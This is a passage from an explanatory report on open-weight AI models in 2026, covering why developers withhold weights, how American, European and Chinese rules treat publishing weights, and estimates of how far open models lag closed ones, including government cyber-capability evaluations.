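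Meta then partly returned to publishing weights. It published the small Muse Glimmer in August, and on 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights. These are the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). The licence has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", which let "many developers" use the model for free.

The letter's reasoning about sharing a technical lead probably still applied. Muse Spark 1.1 trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on at least one coding measure, so Meta had little lead to give away, and by Zuckerberg's 2024 reasoning it could have published the model without losing much. Meta's business model had changed more. By July 2026 Meta was trying to attract developers to its own API, and Zuckerberg was promoting its models as strong and available "at very low cost", according to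 Fortune (2026). This gave Meta a new reason to worry about other hosts offering the same models.

Safety is the other possible explanation, and the one Zuckerberg gave in 2025. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and checked it against the company's thresholds for the most severe risks. That work could account for some of the delay. Safety doesn't explain the commercial terms, because charging large companies for a model doesn't make it safer. Safety and revenue may both have played a part, and nothing Meta has published shows how much weight it gave to each.

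### Closed models from Alibaba and Z.ai

Alibaba and Z.ai also held back some of their models in 2026. Alibaba had kept its top Qwen models closed since late 2025, DeepLearning.AI reported in *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Around the start of April, it released three closed models in three days, according to OODA Loop's *Alibaba Unveils Third Closed-Source AI Model in Focus on Profit*. In March 2026, Z.ai introduced GLM-5-Turbo, a version of its open GLM-5 tuned for long automated tasks, and sold it only as a service. Z.ai promised that its next open model would use what it had learned, but it didn't promise to publish Turbo itself.

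The reasons were mainly commercial. ChinaTalk argued that Chinese developers needed the money because investors had given them far less than their American rivals. Gulf investors, for example, had put about $100 million into Z.ai and MiniMax and about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese government praised open source in its policy documents but had provided little money for it. Analysts cited by DIGITIMES linked Alibaba's decision to tougher competition in online retail, which had reduced the profits that pay for its AI work.

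Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, gave investors a more specific reason on its March earnings call, according to Dolphin Research's transcript, *Zhipu (Trans)* (2026). Customers wanted up to twice as many calls to its models as its computers could handle. Z.ai had therefore begun exploring whether to offer closed models through foreign hosts, which would supply the computers and pay it a share of the revenue from each call. A host can sell access to an open model under the MIT licence without the developer's permission, but it needs a contract to get a closed one.

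MiniMax used a licence for a similar purpose. Its M2.7 model is free only for personal projects and non-commercial research and teaching, according to BestHub, a Chinese developer site. BestHub links such restrictions to cheap coding subscriptions that Alibaba and other large cloud companies had built on open models. Alibaba's cloud business was thus profiting from other developers' free weights while its model team looked for ways to charge for its own.

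ChinaTalk's title turned out to be too strong. Z.ai later published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and in August Alibaba published a Max model larger than any Qwen it had released before. VentureBeat's description, "openness as distribution, proprietary systems as business", fits the year better.

### How long voluntary openness lasts

A company's decision to publish weights seems to last about as long as the business reasons behind it. Meta released a closed flagship model less than two years after Zuckerberg's letter endorsing open releases, and an open one with conditions six months after that. No contract or law prevented either change, and developers who had built on Llama had no claim to the next version.

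The supply of open models is more durable than any one company's policy, because companies publish for different reasons, and those reasons rarely disappear at the same time. While Meta kept Muse Spark closed, Chinese companies filled the gap with their own open models. Companies that sell computing probably have the most lasting motive, since they gain more as AI use grows, although they can also let others pay for the training.

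Companies are least willing to publish the weights of the most capable models. A late entrant that catches up no longer needs to give its model away to find users, and can charge for it instead. Since OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, no company appears to have published the weights of a language model that was the best on the market at the time. Training costs threaten all the smaller developers at once, and a price war in China, where DeepSeek made a 75% discount permanent, has made those costs harder to recover. Future releases may depend largely on whether large hosts agree to pay for models like K3. If they refuse, Moonshot and Alibaba will have the same reason to keep their next models closed as Z.ai had for GLM-5-Turbo.

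## What do American, European and Chinese rules say about publishing weights?

Companies decide most releases based on their own interests, but governments now attach conditions to some. An American developer can publish a model's weights without telling the federal government. A developer that offers a very large model in Europe has to notify the European Commission, even if anyone can download the model. Since 16 October 2026, Chinese developers have had to register some releases with the commerce ministry first.

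### The American decision to wait

In October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which required companies to report on any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train. For open weights, the order only required a study, due within 270 days from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department.

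The NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published on 30 July 2024, assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. It concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government not to restrict publication for the time being, but to collect evidence about what open models can do, compare it with warning signs agreed beforehand, and be ready to impose restrictions if they became necessary.

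A government that waits risks getting its evidence only after the weights are out, when it can no longer recall them. Monitoring can still give some warning, because closed models usually reach a new ability first. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, AISI, did part of this monitoring in July 2026, when they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's ability to help with cyberattacks.

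Biden's Commerce Department also announced an "AI diffusion" export rule on 13 January 2025, a week before he left office. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, with exceptions for close allies. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, since restricting them would achieve little when people could download a better model. American export regulations already had a similar exemption, as they generally don't cover information that its owner has made available to everyone.

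Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the export rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, went further than the NTIA and called for active support of open models. It described the decision whether to release a model openly as "fundamentally up to the developer". The support was mostly easier access to computing for start-ups and academics, and help for small businesses that want to adopt open models. The plan also told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. It did not require developers to publish anything, and it set no new limits on publishing.

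### The federal review and the bills in Congress

By the summer of 2026 the US administration was taking more interest in what developers released. It had used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline for a time, and had set up a review programme for new models. The programme is officially voluntary, but MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls it "voluntary in name only", because companies that refuse to cooperate have reason to fear export controls or other intervention.

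The review apparently excludes both Chinese and American open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group, while some officials were suggesting restrictions on Chinese open models. The evidence for the exclusion is second-hand because the administration has disclosed little about the programme.

If MacCarthy is right, the review covered Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which outsiders could use only through Meta's services, but not Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights Meta had promised to publish. MacCarthy objects that publishing a model's weights doesn't make the model safer. That seems right, and a check before release arguably matters more for open weights, because the developer can't correct a mistake in copies that others hold. It is less likely that companies will publish weights just to avoid the review, because a company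 with a strong closed model would lose far more in fees than it would save in paperwork.

The exclusion also rests on policy rather than statute, so this administration or a later one could drop it, and Congress could override it by law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that Congress has not passed: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

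A regulator can order a company to switch off a closed model months after its launch, but such an order is of limited use against an open model once people have copies. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so it could stop dangerous weights from being published. Developers would also lose the freedom to publish any open model it covered without approval. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions of their models that harm third parties. Developers of open weights cannot monitor or update private copies, so this liability would be a greater burden for them than for closed developers unless the law treated the two differently.

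### California and New York

California nearly made developers responsible for what other people do with the models they publish. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which did not become law. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that such a model didn't help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and they would have needed a way to shut down any model the bill covered.

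A developer can't shut down copies of a model on other people's machines, so the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it to apply the shutdown duty only to copies under the developer's control. Under his changes, anyone who spent at least $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would also have become responsible for the result, while the original developer would have stayed responsible for cheaper modifications.

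The fine-tuning rule was the harder one for developers of open-weight models, because most fine-tuning costs far less than $10 million. Stanford fine-tuned Alpaca for less than $600. Before publishing a large enough model, Meta would have had to consider how anyone might modify it on a small budget. Opponents thought this would end large open releases. Supporters could reply that someone with bad intentions would modify a model in just this way, so a safety law that ignored cheap fine-tuning would miss the main problem.

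Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size, regardless of how they were used, and could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. No open model at the time was large enough to be covered by the bill. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

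A year later Newsom signed a milder law by the same senator, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but relies on disclosure. A developer must publish a report covering the intended uses of a model above that threshold, and any restrictions on its use, by the time it releases the model. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments for each new model. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

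SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes offering it for download. But a company can comply and publish the weights on the same day, because the state has no power to approve or refuse the release. The one difference for published weights is that large developers don't have to explain how they protect them from theft, which they must do for unreleased weights.

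New York followed with the RAISE Act. The legislature's June 2025 version would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to replace most of it with California's approach. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

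### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act gives open-source models a partial exemption, which the American state laws don't. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give businesses that build on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with European copyright law;
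- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A developer is exempt from the first two duties if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. The copyright policy and the summary of training data are still compulsory. Training data is what open-weight developers most often withhold, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. The Act doesn't require Moonshot to publish the data, but it does require an account of the main sources.

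Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that a licence isn't free and open-source for this purpose if it limits use to research or requires companies above a certain size to get separate permission. Google's Gemma 4 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, both under Apache 2.0, meet the licence condition. Kimi K3 almost certainly doesn't, because of the $20 million revenue clause in its licence. Z.ai's security review for the largest companies probably disqualifies GLM-5.3 as well. Developers that adopted stricter licences in 2026 may therefore earn some money from large hosts but face some extra paperwork in Europe.

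#### The 10²⁵ presumption

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate models below that figure.

A common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of which models qualify:

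operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text

Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, about two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Llama 3.1 used all of its 405 billion weights for every token and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the European threshold of 10²⁵. Kimi K2 had more weights but used only 32 billion per token. It trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold.

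Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so its training would pass 10²⁵ operations after 16 trillion tokens, barely more than K2 used. Reaching California's threshold would take 160 trillion tokens. K3 is therefore very probably a systemic-risk model under European rules and probably not a frontier model under California's. The formula leaves out later stages of training, which would raise the total.

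A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold. Developers plan training runs in advance, so they usually have to do this before release. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Otherwise it must test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

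These rules don't require a licence, and the developer can publish without waiting for an answer. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, such an order could affect little more than the official download page.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps developers show that they comply, has an exception similar to the one in the American export rule. Companies that sign the code don't have to meet its security requirements for a model less capable than one anyone can download. When a strong open model is released, regulators therefore expect less protection for weaker closed models.

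European law applies to foreign developers that make a model available in the EU, and uploading it to a public repository can count as doing so. Some developers have tried to exclude Europe through their licences. Meta's terms for Llama 4 gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that others had built on the model. A bank or carmaker could not ignore such a term as easily as an anonymous European downloader could.

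The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes would mainly postpone the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring or medical devices. The proposal left the open-source exemption and the 10²⁵ presumption unchanged.

### China before the export catalogue

For several years, Chinese regulation focused on AI services. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to follow content rules, and many have had to file their algorithms and pass a security assessment. In principle, a company didn't need to file anything just to publish weights for others to run.

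On 17 July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against taking this as a promise that open releases would continue, as some observers had. Xi next said that AI must be kept secure and controllable, and he closed by calling for better safeguards against losing control of it. The phrase about openness dates from a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed. Webster thought Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them.

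Chinese officials were already discussing limits with AI companies. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that the talks began in June and that the commerce ministry led them, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai among the participants. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The talks included unreleased models, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

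Webster argued that the government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so it must have found the risks acceptable. This is plausible, but less so for K3, because Moonshot published it during the talks, when officials may not have agreed on a policy yet.

### The draft of 16 October 2026

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 in AI and the rest in biotechnology and solar power. *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), published by 新华网, the website of the state news agency Xinhua, carries the full announcement.

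The ministries would ban exports of some AI technologies, such as systems that generate and mutate malicious code, and require a licence to export others, such as AI-assisted searching for software vulnerabilities. The most detailed public account of the rules for models is *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. It reports that the draft would ban exports of models of any size trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", the category below it.

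The draft also contains numerical markers for large models: more than 10²⁶ operations, more than two trillion parameters, or abilities among the top ten in the world. If any one of these is enough, the parameter count alone would have covered Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) and Alibaba's Qwen model (2.4 trillion), but not DeepSeek V4 (1.6 trillion). Ability is harder to judge because rankings differ and change from month to month, so a developer could drop out of the top ten between preparing a release and publishing it.

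#### Which exports the draft would cover

China's commerce ministry explained the scope of its revised catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports in a question-and-answer statement published by the state broadcaster's news service (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The ministry counts a transfer of restricted technology from China to another country as an export. It doesn't count a foreign customer's use of a model through an API, because the weights stay where they are. Publishing the weights does move them, but the ministry promises developers an "automatic licence", which it says should in most cases let them export as soon as they file.

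| What the developer does with a restricted model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers it abroad through an API, app or website | Not an export |
| Puts a light version on users' own devices | Not an export |
| Publishes the weights as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs it on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs it on another company's machines abroad | Export licence |

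The catalogue would not cover technology already made public through an open-source release or an academic paper, so control ends at publication. Moonshot would need an automatic licence to publish a restricted successor to K3, but a foreign company that had downloaded K3 in July could keep copying and changing it without any Chinese paperwork.

The draft would make it easier to publish a model's weights than to do some kinds of closed-model business abroad. Z.ai, for example, would need a full export licence to install a restricted closed model on a foreign host's machines, as it was considering in March, but only an automatic licence to publish the same model worldwide. The ministry says the easier treatment is meant to help an open-source ecosystem grow. Keeping strong models out of foreign hands is therefore probably not the government's main concern.

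The automatic licence covers only restricted technologies. Companies can't export banned ones at all, so a model trained on core data would presumably have to stay in China even if its developer wanted to give it away. It is less clear how the rules would treat a general model with strong hacking skills, because the draft restricts AI-assisted vulnerability discovery but bans AI-driven malicious code generation, and a single set of weights may be able to do both. Z.ai, for example, advertised GLM-5.3 partly on its gains in cybersecurity.

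### Registration and the first two companies

The ministries did not wait for the final catalogue before asking companies for information. From the day of the announcement, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register on a commerce ministry website first, even if the export was already under way. Four kinds of transaction count:

- selling the technology to a foreign owner;
- licensing it for use abroad;
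- a change that puts its Chinese owner under foreign control;
- any other case in which the ministry demands registration.

An open-source release fits the second category, since the licence lets people abroad use the model. The form is less suited to such a release, because exporters have to state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. A developer that posts weights on Hugging Face can answer only that anyone in any country can use them for free, for any purpose the licence allows. Exporters also have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. According to 玉渊谭天, companies now mainly want to know whether clearer operating instructions will follow.

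DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies known to have gone through the process. About a week after the announcement, 玉渊谭天 reported that both had registered and had completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. MiniMax's registration covered some recent models and some it had not yet released, according to *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) by 财联社, a Chinese financial news service. A company can therefore register a model before releasing it.

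The announcement describes a registration, with no step at which officials grant permission, although some English headlines made it sound like an approval (e.g. Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*). DeepSeek and MiniMax both finished within a week, which fits a registration. But the news came from a state-linked account that was trying to calm fears of an "AI ban", and neither company immediately replied to Reuters. A small developer, or one whose model the ministry disliked, might have a different experience from these two well-known companies.

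The consultation closed on 15 November, but the ministries can still change the thresholds and the treatment of open-source releases in the final text. Under the announcement, registration continues until the revised catalogue takes effect, when automatic or ordinary licences replace it for restricted models. The ministries also intend to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated, which could happen quickly for AI models.

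### What a developer has to file

Developers are still mostly free to publish small models. Thinking Machines didn't need the US federal government's permission to release Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026, and a model with 26 billion weights is very unlikely to reach California's threshold. In Europe, the company would need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. A student who uploads a model trained with less than about 10²³ operations usually won't need either, because the European Commission uses this figure as a rough lower limit for general-purpose models.

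A Chinese developer of a small model is in nearly the same position if it used no core or important data and the model doesn't specialise in a listed activity such as finding vulnerabilities. But before publishing, the developer has to judge for itself whether it meets these conditions.

The largest releases involve more paperwork. If Moonshot publishes another model of K3's size, it will probably have to register the model in China (or get an automatic licence once the catalogue is in force) and notify the European Commission. An American company that publishes an equally large model would also have to notify the Commission. California would require it to publish a report if training took more than 10²⁶ operations, but no federal law would require it to file anything.

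People who modify published models face the fewest duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the extra training takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, that is more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about as much as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. Almost no one who fine-tunes a model comes near that figure, so a person who removes a model's refusals and posts the result will rarely have to file anything with a regulator as its developer.

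## How far do open-weight models lag behind closed ones?

The NTIA's advice to wait and monitor assumes that closed models reach a dangerous ability some time before an open-weight model does. Most estimates made in 2026 put this lag at two to seven months. They differ because they measure different abilities and count from different dates.

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it:

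capability lag = date the open model's weights came out − date a closed model first reached the same score

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag for several open-weight releases by counting the days since a closed model with about the same score came out. The scores are from an Artificial Analysis index that puts old and new models on one scale. For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which scored about as well.

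| Open-weight model | Weights out | Closed models reached its score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 13 May 2024 (GPT-4o) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 12 September 2024 (o1-preview) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 23 April 2026 (GPT-5.5) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 1 September 2026 (Fable 5.1) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5) | 175 days |

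Raschka names the closed model only for the last two. For the others, counting back from the release date gives the day OpenAI launched the model in brackets, so that is presumably the model they matched.

These lags are measured at each open model's release. They grow afterwards as closed developers keep improving theirs, and by 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Estimates measured at a later date are therefore longer, even if nothing else differs.

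### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark measures lags over several years poorly, because old models score close to zero on hard tests, new models score close to 100% on easy ones, and developers rarely run every model on the same tests. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks, now 41 according to its *Overview*, into one number called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

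Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. It gives 50% when C equals D, and with α = 1 it gives 73% when C is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher.

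The formula allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose α is 1 for both an easy and a hard benchmark. Model A scores 50% on the easy one and model B scores 73%, so B is one unit above A. B scores 50% on the hard one, so the hard benchmark's difficulty equals B's capability. If model C scores 73% on the hard benchmark, it is one unit above B and two above A.

Real data never fit this neatly, so a program looks for the values that come closest to matching all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, according to its *FAQ*.

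The method treats capability as a single quantity, which Ho and colleagues admit is wrong. Claude models, for instance, did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. A model can therefore match another's index score and still be much weaker at a particular task.

### Epoch's estimates of three and four months

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 index points, since January 2023. In May 2026, it repeated the analysis for the first five months of that year and found a lag of four months, or 8 points, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

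For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it repeatedly resampled its benchmark scores and recalculated the index. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations.

The four-month estimate rests on a generous rule, which counts an open model as having caught up once it could plausibly be as good as the closed one. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 points and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5, but the uncertainty range for K2.6 ran from 148 to 159, so it could plausibly have been the better model. When Epoch AI required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The 8-point gap also suggests a longer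 lag, because Epoch found that the best closed models had gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take almost seven months. An open model might therefore match a closed one after about four months, and probably does after about six.

These averages describe the best open models, most of which need a server. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Epoch doesn't seem to have updated that estimate. *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, runs to the end of October 2026 and includes no newer figure for consumer hardware.

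### AISI's tests of hacking ability

In July 2026, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in one dangerous ability, hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on short tasks and a long simulated attack.

The 70 short tasks each tested a specific skill, such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI considers 18 of them solvable by a technical person with little security experience, 8 solvable only by an expert with at least ten years of it, and the other 44 somewhere in between. Each model got five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek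 V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

In the long test, called "The Last Ones", a model that already has access to a simulated company network must carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 on average, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 is seven months older than DeepSeek V4 Pro and wasn't among the best models at hacking when it was released.

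GLM-5.2 thus has two lags, although it has only one release date:

| Test | GLM-5.2 performs like | Released | Lag on 16 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 131 days (about 4 months) |
| 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 204 days (almost 7 months) |

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the attack and then stalled. Small weaknesses matter more in a long task because the steps depend on each other. A model with a 98% chance of completing each step would finish all 32 in about 52% of runs. At 95% per step, it would finish in only about 19%, although a test of short tasks might barely show the difference. Real agents can retry failed steps, so this arithmetic exaggerates the effect. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or was worse at planning over a long task.

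AISI treats the long test as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. Still, breaking into a company is more like the 32-step attack than a set of separate exercises, so the seven-month figure is probably closer to the lag in what an attacker could do unaided. Both figures are shorter than most of the 6-to-10-month lags AISI measured in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

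#### What the runs cost

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, five months later, cost $0.28, or about a forty-fifth as much. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so what it actually paid may have been different.

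### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

The American institute, CAISI, tested GLM-5.2 at about the same time, downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks, CAISI likened it to Opus 4.6, as AISI had done for the short tasks, which makes the lag four months.

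The individual scores, in per cent, show how much the gap depends on the test:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
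| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | building attacks on known flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Almost no measurable gap remains in mathematics. In coding, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, whose problems are public, but by 36 points on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but on CAISI's own software benchmark it was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

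### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights, and ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies mainly on ExploitBench and "The Last Ones".

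ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. More powerful attacks earn more points, from crashing the program up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which the leading American models achieved on an average of 20 flaws.

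In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, whereas the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The test is easier than a real attack in some ways, because the network has no active defenders and there is no penalty for triggering an alarm.

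The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. On Raschka's general measure, K3 was 95 days behind, about level with GPT-5.5, but its ExploitBench score was well below the 40.7% that CAISI had recorded for GPT-5.5 two weeks earlier. K3's lag in building exploits was therefore probably longer than 95 days, although the two test runs may not be fully comparable, since GLM-5.2's score changed by three points between them. The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learned partly from the outputs of Claude models, whose filters block advanced hacking requests.

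### Why the estimates differ

Even within one field, whether an open-weight model lags behind closed ones can depend on the test. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, which put the model ahead of two of the best closed models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 trailed both on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

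Scores also depend on how hard testers try to get the best from a model. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. AISI made no such effort for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI tested the closed models with their external filters off, but the public uses them with the filters on, so an open model may already be more capable for requests that the filters block.

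Developers can also train a model to do well on the kinds of questions used in public benchmarks. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers pursue public scores more aggressively. GLM-5.2's results on the two software benchmarks are consistent with this, though PortBench also gives the strongest models more room to outscore the others. If Epoch is right, indexes built largely on public benchmarks understate the lag.

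Closed developers do not release everything they have, which has the same effect. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, and it scored 19 points higher on ExploitBench than Opus 4.8, which ordinary customers can use. Raschka counts only publicly available models. Outsiders cannot calculate how far open-weight models lag behind closed developers' internal models, because the companies seldom disclose when those internal models reached a given score.

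Finally, the measured lag depends on the date it is counted from. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported Epoch's October 2026 result, which came from a version of the index with additional cybersecurity benchmarks. GLM-5.3 led the open models with 160 points (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), between GPT-5.4, which scored 157 and came out in March, and GPT-5.5, which scored 162 and came out in April. Epoch counted back from October, but Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, when the lag was only four to five months. Epoch's figure of six to seven months therefore does not show that the gap has widened since AISI measured it in July.

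### Is the gap closing?

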